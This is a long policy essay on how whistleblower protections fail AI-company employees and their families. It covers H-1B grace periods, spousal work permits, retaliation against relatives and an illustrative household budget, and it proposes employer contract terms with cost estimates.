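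Ajay Kumar Sharma, an IT worker on an H-1B visa, lost his job in December 2025. He had an offer by February, but the new employer did not file his papers within the 60-day grace period. He, his wife and their children returned to India with no income and about $8,500 in lease obligations, according to his account in Business Standard's *H-1B visa delay forces Indian worker, family out of US*. Sharma was not a whistleblower, but a whistleblower on the same visa would have the same 60 days, and companies might hesitate to hire her.

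She might not get all 60 days, because officials can shorten or refuse the grace period. Fragomen's *DHS Proposes Eliminating Discretionary 60-Day Nonimmigrant Grace Period* (2026) reports that they rarely did so until recent months, when refusals became more common.

On 11 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing the grace period. According to El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S*, the worker and her family would then lose their legal status the day after her job ended, and could face deportation proceedings if they stayed. DHS argues that a work visa should last only as long as the work. It also wants to save the time officials spend checking for grace periods, which it says may have been necessary for more than 1.9 million applications since late 2017. Shen, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers,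 objects that this number does not show how much time abolition would save.

DHS had not published a final rule by 25 November, according to The Signal's *EB1A Experts Publishes Guide on DHS Proposal Affecting Laid-off Visa Workers* (2026), a visa firm's press release. Manifest Law (2026), another immigration firm, notes that the rule creating the grace period took about 12.5 months from proposal to taking effect. At that pace, the change would take effect around September 2027.

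The proposal would also give employers more power over a whistleblower. Companies must tell the government when an H-1B worker's job ends, and Fragomen expects deportation proceedings to be more likely in visa categories that require this notice. A company that dismissed a researcher for a safety report could therefore set off her family's removal just by filing the required notice. The company would have to offer to pay her reasonable travel costs home, but not her family's.

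### The work permit for compelling circumstances

Some dismissed workers can apply to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles visa petitions, for a one-year work permit for people in "compelling circumstances". USCIS (2023) lists employer retaliation as an example. The agency also recognises harm to a family, such as having to sell the home at a loss and take the children out of school. The permit still existed in September 2026, when Manifest Law listed it among the applications for which officials have to check grace periods.

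To qualify for a compelling circumstances work permit, an engineer needs an approved green card petition and must still be waiting for a visa to become available, which excludes most people who arrived recently. She must also apply while she is in valid status or in the grace period. Her spouse and minor children can apply too, according to Mondaq's *USCIS Releases Updated Eligibility Criteria For Compelling Circumstances EADs*. If DHS abolished the grace period, she would have to apply before her job ended, possibly before the retaliation she needed to prove had happened.

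The permit is also slow. Constangy's *USCIS issues guidance on “compelling circumstances” EADs*, written after the 2023 guidance, puts the wait at five to almost 15 months, during which the applicant cannot work. USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) said that applying within the 60 days could let workers stay longer, but the agency has since archived that page, and officials now treat it as out of date in at least some visitor-visa cases. Workers used to switch to visitor status while they looked for a job, but Mondaq's *H-1B To B-1/B-2 Change Of Status After Termination* describes growing resistance to such requests.

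If an H-1B worker suffers retaliation for reporting that her employer broke the visa programme's rules on pay and conditions, federal rules let USCIS overlook a gap in her status when a new employer petitions for her. A researcher who reports a dangerous model gets no such help. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers on visas stay and work while their complaints are pending. This would provide much of the missing protection, but it is not in the bill before Congress.

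Even interim relief might not solve the problem. If a court ordered a company to pay a researcher but let it keep her away from its models, she would have an income but might not have a job that counted for her visa. Manifest Law notes that the DHS proposal does not settle when employment ends for someone on severance pay or garden leave (paid leave before a job formally ends).

### When a partner's job depends on the same visa

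A second salary usually protects a household against the loss of the first. Many H-1B families lack this protection because an H-4 spouse needs a permit to work, and can generally get one only after the H-1B worker has an approved green card petition. Even when the spouse has a permit, the worker's dismissal can end both incomes, because the spouse's status and right to work depend on the worker's status.

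An employee's spouse may already be out of work while waiting for a permit renewal. Spouses who applied in time to renew a work permit could previously keep working for up to 540 days after it expired. DHS ended that extension for renewals filed since 30 October 2025 and made the change final in October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *Preventing Work Authorization Gaps* (2026). The government has also put abolishing H-4 work permits on its long-term agenda, though Reddy Neumann Brown, an immigration law firm, found no proposed rule.

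### When a relative works for the same company

Miriam Regalado and her fiancé, Eric Thompson, both worked for North American Stainless, a steel company in Kentucky. In 2002 she filed a sex discrimination complaint against the company with a federal agency. The company fired Thompson about three weeks after the agency notified it of the complaint. In *Thompson v. North American Stainless* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled without dissent that he could sue under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, if the company had fired him to punish her.

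The Court reasoned that an employee might well keep quiet if she knew that complaining would cost her fiancé his job. Dismissing him could therefore be unlawful retaliation against her. He could bring the case himself because Title VII lets any "person claiming to be aggrieved" sue, and the company had hurt him in order to hurt her. The Court refused to list the relationships that count. It thought dismissing a close family member would almost always qualify, and a milder reprisal against an acquaintance almost never would.

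The same reasoning makes sense for a safety report, but the wording of the whistleblower statutes makes it harder to apply. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a company to discriminate against an employee "in the terms and conditions of employment" because of something that employee did. If an AI developer dismissed a researcher's husband because of her report, it could argue that her own terms had not changed and that he had reported nothing. Her lawyer could answer that a company should not escape the law by punishing someone else instead. It is uncertain how a court would decide. Dodd-Frank seems less likely to protect the husband, because it covers a "whistleblower" and he has told the SEC nothing. The False Claims Act seems more likely to protect him, since it covers employees punished for the acts of "associated others".

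Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers most reports of lawbreaking, and since 2016 it has forbidden employers to retaliate against an employee for being a family member of the whistleblower. SB 53's chapter on catastrophic risk has no similar clause, so if a couple both work for an AI developer and one of them reports a risk, the other is better protected if the report identifies a broken law. The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects relatives at work, but British law does not.

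The American rules do little for a whistleblower's husband who works at a different AI company. If her former employer persuades his to dismiss him, Thompson's case is a poor precedent, because both people in it worked for the company that retaliated. If the couple work at the same company, a scandal caused by her disclosure could reduce the value of both their shares, and so of their savings.

### Care duties and the job in another city

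A researcher who shares custody of a child may need the other parent's agreement, or a court's permission, to move the child to another city. One who looks after a parent with dementia may be unable to move at all. This is less of a problem in San Francisco, where several AI developers are within commuting distance. But if those few companies all reject a researcher who cannot move, she can't take a job in London or Seattle as a colleague without such duties could.

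A court may reduce a dismissed employee's back pay if she does not look for similar work, but courts generally do not expect her to move to another city to find it. If caring for dependants keeps her from moving, that should not reduce her award, but she may go longer without a salary while she waits for it.

A new job nearby can also leave a carer worse off. Federal and Californian law give employees job-protected leave to look after a seriously ill relative only after 12 months with an employer. A mother who finds work soon after her dismissal would have to work another 12 months to qualify, and could lose the new job if her child needed her at home for six weeks before then.

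An employer can hurt a carer without dismissing her, for example by ending her work-from-home arrangement. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a Title VII case, the Supreme Court observed that a schedule change may matter little to many workers but a great deal to a young mother with children at school. Whistleblower statutes that forbid discrimination in working conditions should cover such a change, though the carer would still have to prove why the company made it.

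### One household over a year

In this invented example, an engineer on an H-1B visa works in San Francisco for a listed AI developer. She has an approved green card petition but faces a long wait for the card. Her husband's work permit has expired and his renewal is pending. They have two school-age children, one of whom needs regular medical treatment, so they want to keep the same insurance.

The company dismisses her after she makes a safety report and gives her no severance pay. The family has $100,000 in cash, plus shares it cannot sell. It spends $8,200 a month before health insurance, assuming $5,000 for rent and $3,200 for everything else. COBRA health coverage costs another $2,300 a month, based on the 2025 average premium. She also spends $3,000 on an employment lawyer and $4,000 on immigration lawyers and fees.

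| Month | What happens | Spent | Cash left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She complains to the Labor Department at the end of the month. Company health cover also runs until then | $11,200 | $88,800 |
| 2 | COBRA begins. Just before day 60, she applies for the compelling-circumstances permit | $14,500 | $74,300 |
| 3 | She is waiting for the permit and cannot work | $10,500 | $63,800 |
| 4–6 | No change | $31,500 | $32,300 |
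| 7 | The earliest likely date for the permit passes. She may now move her retaliation case to federal court | $10,500 | $21,800 |
| 8–9 | No change | $21,000 | $800 |
| 10 | The cash runs out | $10,500 | –$9,700 |
| 11–12 | The family borrows | $21,000 | –$30,700 |

If the Labor Department took 272 days to decide, its average in 2018, the decision would come near the end of month 10. By then the family would be in debt. If the permit arrived in month 7 and she found work at once, the savings would last. If DHS had already abolished the grace period, the family would probably have to leave in month 1.

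The example includes no unemployment benefits, because California expects claimants to be legally able to work and might reject someone waiting for a permit. A citizen in her position could receive up to $11,700 over six months and would not need the immigration lawyers. The citizen's family would run out of money in month 11 instead of month 10, and would end the year about $15,000 in debt.

If the engineer wins, a year's back pay in cash might be about $280,000, far more than the family owes. But the family needs money sooner, and the company may be able to tell. In month 9 it might offer her $90,000 to settle. She might have to accept it to pay the rent, while an engineer with a working partner could wait for the full amount.

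### The same household with $2 million in shares

AI company employees are unusually well paid, so they may not need help. Suppose the same engineer also has $2 million in vested shares that she can sell on the open market. Even if tax took 35 per cent of the proceeds, she could cover the $30,700 shortfall by selling about $47,000 worth, less than 3 per cent of her holding. She could pay for COBRA and good lawyers, and refuse the company's $90,000.

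For a household like this, the objection is right about rent and insurance premiums. It would be hard to justify spending public money to help it through the year when a nurse who reports a dangerous hospital may have no savings. The engineer may still stay quiet to protect a large unvested grant, and a court should compensate her if she loses it through retaliation, but she does not need that money urgently.

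The wealth from her shares lets her hire a better immigration lawyer than most people can, but she still has to find a sponsor or qualify for some other permission to stay in the country, and her husband's right to work still depends on her status. She also still needs the other parent's consent to take her child to London.

The objection also applies to fewer people than the average pay figures suggest. Andrew Ho could not use his OpenAI shares to pay bills until the company listed, and most holders at Anthropic still face selling restrictions. Many share options expire about three months after an employee leaves unless she pays to turn them into shares. Contractors who test models may have no equity.

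### Which losses the laws cover, and when

The table lists the main whistleblower laws alongside the general American rules on benefits, insurance and visas. "After winning" includes after a settlement. The entries for Dodd-Frank and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be much the same as those for Sarbanes-Oxley, except that Dodd-Frank claims go straight to court.

| Loss | Sarbanes-Oxley | California section 1102.5 | European Directive | British law | General American rules |
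|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | After winning, or sooner if the Labor Department orders the job back | After winning, or sooner with an injunction | After winning, or sooner where national law provides interim relief | At once with interim relief, otherwise after winning | Partly at once, through unemployment benefits |
| Unvested shares | After winning, if the court counts them | After winning, if the court counts them | After winning, depending on national law | After winning, perhaps sooner with interim relief | Not covered |
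| Employer's health insurance | After winning | After winning | After winning | After winning, perhaps sooner with interim relief | At once, but the family pays |
| Right to stay in the country | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | At once, usually for up to 60 days |
| A relative's job at the same company | Unsettled | After winning | After winning | Not covered | Not covered |
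| Extra care and moving costs | After winning, if she can prove them | After winning, if she can prove them | After winning, depending on national law | After winning, if she can prove them | Not covered |

British law comes closest to protecting a family's income from the start, provided the employee gets interim relief. No whistleblower law in the table protects the family's immigration status, even if the employee wins her case. An order to reinstate her may be of little use if she has had to leave the country and needs a new visa to return.

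### What studies of whistleblowers' families found

In *Whistleblowing*, Lennane (1993) surveyed 35 Australians who had exposed corruption or danger to the public. All of them had suffered for it, and 29 said that the victimisation began immediately after their first internal complaint. Long-term relationships broke up in seven cases. Thirty of the whistleblowers had 77 children between them and reported that 60 of those children had suffered too.

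These alarming results show that whistleblowing can seriously harm a family, but not how often it does. Lennane found her subjects through a support group's publicity campaign, which would have attracted people with bad experiences. She relied on parents' own accounts and had no comparison group of families going through an ordinary dismissal or divorce.

Kenny and Fotaki, in *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing*, surveyed whistleblowers and found that those who left their jobs could lose the money and time they needed to rebuild a career, while their legal and personal expenses rose. In 2011, Wilkes and colleagues interviewed a small group of Australian nurses about how whistleblowing had affected their families. The nurses described strained relationships and unwelcome public attention. Although nurses and AI researchers differ greatly in pay, they probably differ less in how a long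 dispute at work affects their marriages.

No published study appears to compare whistleblowers with and without dependants, or to measure the effect of dependants on AI company staff. A parent with no other income probably thinks harder before reporting, but some parents may speak up because they fear for their children's future. It is unknown which effect is stronger.

### Whether a financial cushion makes people speak

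The best evidence that money affects reporting comes from Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020). They found that after large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were about real problems.

The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. This fits the idea that some employees already knew about a danger and were waiting until they could afford to report it. If benefits had merely encouraged people to complain about everything, complaints would probably have risen at well-run companies too.

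This is good evidence about ordinary workplaces, but it is hard to know how far it applies to an AI lab. The complaints were about dangers at work, which often threaten the person complaining, while an AI researcher may be worried about harm to strangers. Unemployment benefits are also tiny compared with her pay, since an extra $100 a week would replace less than 2 per cent of an engineer's $5,400 weekly cash salary. Support large enough to affect her decision would have to come from another source, such as interim pay.

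Immigration status seems to affect reporting too. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* examined a programme that made people arrested by local police more likely to be deported. Safety complaints from workplaces with many Hispanic workers fell, while injuries there rose. An engineer with a valid visa faces a much smaller risk than many of those workers did. But she too may decide that a complaint is not worth endangering her family's right to stay in the country, and the DHS proposal would give her more reason to think so.

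### Special rules for families or faster relief for everyone

One response could be rules written for families, such as extra payments for each child or free health insurance for a whistleblower's dependants. The money would go to the households with the most bills. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a dependant, and an engineer who sends half her salary to her parents in Manila might not qualify. If employers had to pay for the benefits, they would also have a reason to prefer staff without children.

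Faster relief for everyone avoids these difficulties. If a judge could, within a few weeks, order a company to keep paying a dismissed employee and insuring her family, the engineer in the example would not run out of money in month 10. A colleague without dependants would get the same order, so nobody would have to ask about the engineer's children, even though the order would help her more.

Employers would object to paying some people whose claims later failed. A test like Britain's, which screens out weak cases early, would limit that cost. For the engineer in the example, a year's cash salary would be about $280,000. Paying that would be much easier for a large AI developer than going without it would be for her family. A small company would find it harder to pay, and a court might reasonably take that into account.

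For income and insurance, then, fast general relief looks better than special rules for families. But it would not protect a husband whom the company dismissed in his wife's place, so federal law would still need a clause like California's. It also would not change the 60-day limit. An engineer on full interim pay could still have to take her children out of school and leave the country before a judge heard her case, unless Congress or DHS let the family stay until it was over.

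## What AI developers would have to add

Faster relief would keep the engineer's family out of debt, but somebody has to pay for it. The money could come from the state, charities, rewards funded by fines, or the employer. Only the employer can also help with her shares, visa sponsorship and reference.

### Relief money in South Korea

South Korea has a public scheme that can pay a whistleblower's family directly. Article 27 of the *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011) lets a whistleblower, a relative or anyone living with the whistleblower ask a government commission for relief money. It can cover medical and psychological treatment, moving costs, legal fees, lost wages and other serious financial losses. Once it has paid, the commission takes over the family's claim against the employer, up to the amount paid. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Corruption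 2026*, describe similar relief for relatives and cohabitants under Korea's separate anti-corruption law.

The 2011 Act also presumes that any penalty within two years of a report is retaliation, whereas California's presumption lasts 90 days. But the Act covers only breaches of listed laws, on subjects such as food safety and medical services. It would not protect a researcher who reported a danger that involved no breach of those laws.

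The scheme has paid out very little. Moon (2021), in *Hong Seong-guk "Fundamental Measures Including Litigation Expense Support Needed"*, reported that in ten years the commission had paid 15.9 million won towards litigation in six cases and 29.2 million won for all other losses in 18 cases. The total was about $38,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The household in the earlier example, which spends $10,500 a month including insurance, would spend that in less than four months.

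Part of the reason is that until April 2021 the commission paid only for lawsuits aimed at undoing the retaliation. It has since widened the rules and promised to publicise the scheme better, so payments may have grown. The design is still worth copying because the state can recover its money from the employer, which means taxpayers would not end up subsidising a well-paid engineer whose employer was at fault.

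### What the charities pay for

In the United States, charities do some of this work. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide last updated in November 2025, lists three organisations that help AI insiders. LASST pays legal costs in American cases. Psst and The Signals Network work worldwide and can also pay for therapy, security and living costs. All three offer free legal advice, and callers can remain anonymous at first.

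Some of this help is available to families. AIWI's *LASST* page lists family members who support a whistleblower as eligible, so a husband might qualify if he needed his own lawyer because his wife had kept documents on their home computer.

Psst also runs a digital safe where workers can deposit information without deciding to go public. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, thinks this can solve the problem of who goes first, because Psst can match workers with similar concerns. AIWI tries to help even earlier through its Third Opinion service, which lets an insider consult independent experts without committing to a report. If she is still worried, AIWI refers her to organisations whose conversations with her are legally privileged, and helps her look for money if she needs it.

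These groups are probably most useful before an employee makes a report, when a lawyer can still tell her how to word it and whom to send it to so that she is protected. They are less able to support a family for a year. Each group decides which cases to take and how much to give, and they typically don't cover long-term living costs. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases between $20,000 and $200,000. The household in the example spent $130,700 in its year without work, mostly on rent, food and insurance.

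### The argument over rewards

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a government office that would receive tips about AI companies and reward whistleblowers with a share of any resulting penalty. They suggest the SEC's range of 10 to 30 per cent, or more if the penalties are too small to make up for a lost career. They see grounds for going higher because AI staff may give up very high pay, the industry is close-knit, and a company can gain a great deal by breaking a rule that slows it down.

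The federal bill before Congress offers no such awards. In Financier Worldwide's *Warn without fear*, Luskin explains that Congress typically provides them only when it passes comprehensive standards for an industry. An award is a share of a fine, and a company can be fined only for breaking a rule. California's SB 53 sets rules but caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Thirty per cent of that is $300,000, a little over half of what the engineer in the example earned in a year, including her shares. The fine would have to be about $1.9 million for the same percentage to replace her full year's pay.

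There is reasonable evidence that rewards encourage reporting, though little of it comes from AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the SEC has paid at least 444 whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion, an average of about $5 million each. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. Their own study covers 30 well-known whistleblowers, picked at random from public lists. At least 26 had a moral motive and eight had a financial one, but only four had used a procedure that could have paid them. The sample includes nobody who stayed silent, so it cannot show how many people a reward would have persuaded to report.

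Offering money might also deter people who would otherwise report out of conscience, if they don't want to look greedy. Beri and Baker concede that experiments on this have had conflicting results.

For a family, the bigger problem is the wait. The engineer's savings ran out in month 10, and an award can take years. Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, paid $415 million in 2016 over its misuse of customers' money. The SEC awarded three whistleblowers $83 million two years later, according to Lawfare. New programmes are also slow to start. Congress passed laws on money-laundering tips in 2020 and 2022, but the award rule described in American Banker's *Fincen whistleblowers could earn 30% of penalties in new rule* was still a proposal in 2026.

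Rewards may attract opportunists too. Schneier on Security's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* warns about bounty "farmers", who could become more of a nuisance once they use AI. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm unless officials punish companies because of them.

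This seems to underestimate the work of reading the tips. Beri and Baker themselves cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort them, and a true warning about a model due out next month could still be unread when the model is released. An AI office could reduce the number of tips by requiring senders to prove, through a lawyer if necessary, that they had worked with the company. Because a larger fine would bring a larger award, an insider might also wait for a violation to get worse before reporting it, and that would be harder to prevent.

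A reward would be a welcome extra for an employee who exposes serious lawbreaking, but her family could not live on the chance of getting one. An employee who warned of a danger when no rule had been broken would receive nothing.

### Seven terms for an employment contract

The employer can help a whistleblower on the day it dismisses her, because it runs the payroll and the health plan, keeps the share records and sponsors the visa. Having to pay her during the dispute would also give it a reason to check its case before dismissing her. But the company would be judging its own accusers, so it would have to give up that role.

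An outside adjudicator, rather than the company, could decide whether to dismiss an employee. Both sides would choose a retired judge or experienced arbitrator from an agreed panel, and the person chosen would see the evidence under a duty of secrecy. The company could cut off the employee's access to its systems at once but would have to give written reasons within three days. The dismissal would take effect only when the adjudicator ruled.

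A report would qualify for protection if the employee reasonably believed it showed a danger or a breach of law, and made it to a manager or someone on an agreed list.

| Term | Trigger | Duration | Who decides | Loss it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and family health cover | Dismissal within a year of a report | Until the ruling, for up to 12 months | The adjudicator, with a first check within 21 days | Salary and insurance |
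| Vesting paused, with equal access to share sales | The same. For share sales, any departure | Until the ruling. For share sales, as long as she holds shares | The adjudicator | Unvested shares, and vested shares she cannot sell |
| Visa sponsorship | The same, for staff on work visas | Until the ruling, or sooner if the law requires | The adjudicator, within immigration law | The family's right to stay |
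| Agreed reference and no blacklisting | Any departure after a report | Ten years, including under a new owner | The adjudicator, who can award a fixed sum | Future jobs |
| Protection for relatives on staff | Action against a relative or partner within a year of the report | As for the whistleblower | The adjudicator | The second salary |
| Named regulators and evaluators | Signing the contract | During the job and afterwards | Board members who are not employees draw up the list | Dismissal for talking to the wrong person |
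| Independent lawyer | Her first request for advice, even before a report | Until the dispute ends, up to $75,000 | She picks the lawyer, and an outside administrator pays | Legal fees |

While vesting is paused, a dismissed employee earns no new shares but keeps her claim to the unvested ones. If she wins her case, she gets vesting credit for the paused months. If she loses, she forfeits the shares she would have forfeited on the day of her dismissal. The company would also have to pause the deadline for using any share options that would expire after she leaves.

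The reference clause would cover private telephone calls as well as letters. A developer that broke it would owe the whistleblower a fixed sum, perhaps six months' pay, so that she would not have to prove which job she had lost because of a call. The clause could not stop a competitor from deciding on its own that she was a risk.

Relatives need their own clause because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, both spouses in the Bay Area often work in AI. This clause would protect a whistleblower's spouse only if the spouse worked for the same developer.

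The list would name bodies such as the SEC, the European AI Office and METR, and state what kinds of material each may see. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak over his contact with METR, such a list would have given both sides a document to argue from, though it would not have settled whether the dismissal was right. By Korbak's account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company put nothing in writing.

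OpenAI already offers parts of two of these terms. It has promised not to cancel vested shares, and its policy lists government bodies that staff may report to. No leading developer appears to have publicly promised any of the other terms, beyond general bans on retaliation.

Several terms come from other people's proposals. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies not to interfere with vested shares and to let staff report to an independent organisation. Gitau and colleagues want federal law to cover shares and visa status, and to allow injunctions once there is reasonable cause to believe a company has retaliated. The clauses on relatives and blacklisting are modelled on the European Directive, and the clause on pay during the dispute is modelled on British interim relief. The private adjudicator, the pause in vesting and the company-funded lawyer are new suggestions.

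### The same household with the package

The engineer in the earlier example starts with $100,000 in cash. Her cash salary of about $280,000 a year leaves roughly $15,500 a month after tax, if a third goes to tax, and the family spends $8,200 a month apart from insurance.

With the package, her employer tells her in month 1 that it intends to dismiss her and removes her access to unreleased models. Three weeks later, the adjudicator finds that she has an arguable case. Her pay continues, the children stay on the company's health plan, and she draws on the lawyers' budget instead of her savings. If the ruling comes at the end of month 6, the family has about $143,800, compared with $32,300 without the package.

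Her 60 days to find a new visa sponsor do not begin until the ruling, as long as the company can lawfully keep employing her. In the meantime, another employer can petition for her, and her husband's work permit application can go ahead. If the government abolishes the 60-day grace period, this extra time will be worth more to the family than the money.

If she wins, she gets her job back and credit for six months of vesting, worth about $140,000. If she loses, her savings would cover the family's bills for more than a year at the old rate of $10,500 a month, though a visa problem could still force them to leave the country. Either way, she still has savings in month 9, when she might otherwise have nearly run out and had to settle for $90,000.

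She should still complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of learning that the company means to dismiss her. A private ruling could easily come after that deadline, and using the package should not require her to give up her statutory rights.

### What ten disputes would cost

| Item | Assumption for each dispute | Ten disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Six months at $280,000 a year | $1,400,000 |
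| Family health cover | Six months at $26,993 a year | $135,000 |
| Employee's lawyer | $75,000 | $750,000 |
| Adjudicator | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Immigration lawyer | $4,000, for four employees | $16,000 |
| Shares credited to winners | $140,000, for three employees | $420,000 |
| Total | | $3,321,000 |

The lawyer's fee is within AIWI's range for retaliation cases. The adjudicator's fee and the numbers of visa holders and employees who win are guesses. The total leaves out payroll taxes and the company's own legal fees, but it assumes that every employee has a family to insure and that the adjudicator dismisses no claim early. If every dispute lasted a year, the total would rise to about $5.3 million.

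Ten disputes a year would be one for every 530 people at a company with Anthropic's headcount. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and $3.3 million is about two-thirds of one per cent of that. The same sum is a little more than twice the average stock compensation reported for one OpenAI employee. A start-up with 30 staff would find even one dispute expensive, and would probably need insurance or a fund shared with other companies.

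### Poor performers and leakers

An employee who expects a bad review could file a safety report in the hope of getting six months' pay. The first check is meant to catch such reports. If her manager had recorded missed deadlines before she reported anything, and there is no evidence that the report affected his decision, the adjudicator could let the dismissal take effect within three weeks.

A developer could afford even a large number of weak claims. If one with 5,000 staff dismissed 2 per cent of them each year and every dismissed employee filed a hopeless claim, three weeks' pay for all 100 would cost about $1.6 million, plus the adjudicators' fees. A mediocre researcher with a sincere concern might sometimes keep her salary for months longer than a colleague who had said nothing. That is unfair to the colleague, but it is a modest drawback of a system that lets staff report without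 risking their rent.

Companies would be more reluctant to pay somebody they suspect of leaking. The podcaster Rob Wiblin cites a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that OpenAI's October dismissals resulted from a leak investigation. But a company could keep paying a suspected leaker and still cut off her access to its secrets within the hour. The contract also would not protect an employee who sent model weights to a competitor or launch plans to a newspaper.

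The difficult case is an employee who warned her manager and also talked to a newspaper. The adjudicator would ask whether the company would have dismissed her for the leak alone. She would draw her salary in the meantime, so some leakers would receive money they did not deserve. The company could reclaim it from anyone who lied to the adjudicator, but a broader right to reclaim pay would frighten honest employees, who also cannot be sure of winning.

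### Where visa and insurance rules get in the way

A contract cannot override immigration law. A developer cannot sponsor an H-1B worker it no longer employs, and a worker it pays to stay at home may soon lose her status. The safest course is to give her real work that fits her visa petition and requires no access to confidential information, such as testing models that are already public. An invented job could damage her later visa applications.

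Many health plans cover only people who are working or on approved leave, and an insurer may refuse to make an exception. The developer could then pay the family's COBRA premiums and promise not to claim "gross misconduct" while the case was undecided. Highly paid staff might owe tax on that benefit.

### Promises a company can withdraw

A company can usually change its own policies. Pacific Bell promised its managers job security and later ended the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could do this after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, if it did not interfere with vested benefits. A developer that published the seven terms only as a policy could probably withdraw them in the same way.

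An individual contract is harder to change if changes require the employee's written consent. It should also provide that no later change affects a report she has already made. The developer could put a year's expected costs into a trust, so that she could pay her rent without first having to sue for her salary.

But a company could still offer next year's recruits a weaker contract, and the developer most likely to punish its critics is the least likely to offer the package. Competition for staff may help a little. Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear it will make it harder to hire and keep talented people. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses hope that employees who can compare policies will push companies to improve them.

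A statute would also bind unwilling companies, and employees could not sign away its protections. But it would take longer to put in place, and a later legislature could repeal it. Legal 500 reported that the federal whistleblower bill was still pending in November 2026. The bill would not guarantee pay during a dispute or protect an employee's visa.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiblin thinks it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state law. An employee in California could gain a federal right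 to report, while her employer is freed from some of the state duties whose breach she can report today.

An outside auditor with access to personnel records could find patterns that one employee cannot see. It could calculate what share of the people who raised concerns left within a year, and compare that with the rate for other staff. It could also check whether the company had forgiven others for the breach it cited against a critic. An audit would not replace anyone's lost salary, but its findings would help even employees who had settled and promised to keep quiet.

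AI companies have accepted outside audits in principle. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to Koch and his co-authors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral commitment gives an employee no grounds to sue. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, Financial Express reported. Neither commitment clearly covers how a company treats its staff. An auditor that depends on the developer for fees and access may also hesitate to embarrass it.

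For an employee who needs money next month, the contract is the most useful of the three, and a developer could sign one without waiting for Congress. The contract should let the auditor publish, without the company's approval, its figures on staff who raise concerns. Legislators could then make the terms compulsory for large developers, starting with pay until a case is decided and protection for relatives. Neither involves immigration law, and British and Californian law already contain versions of them.
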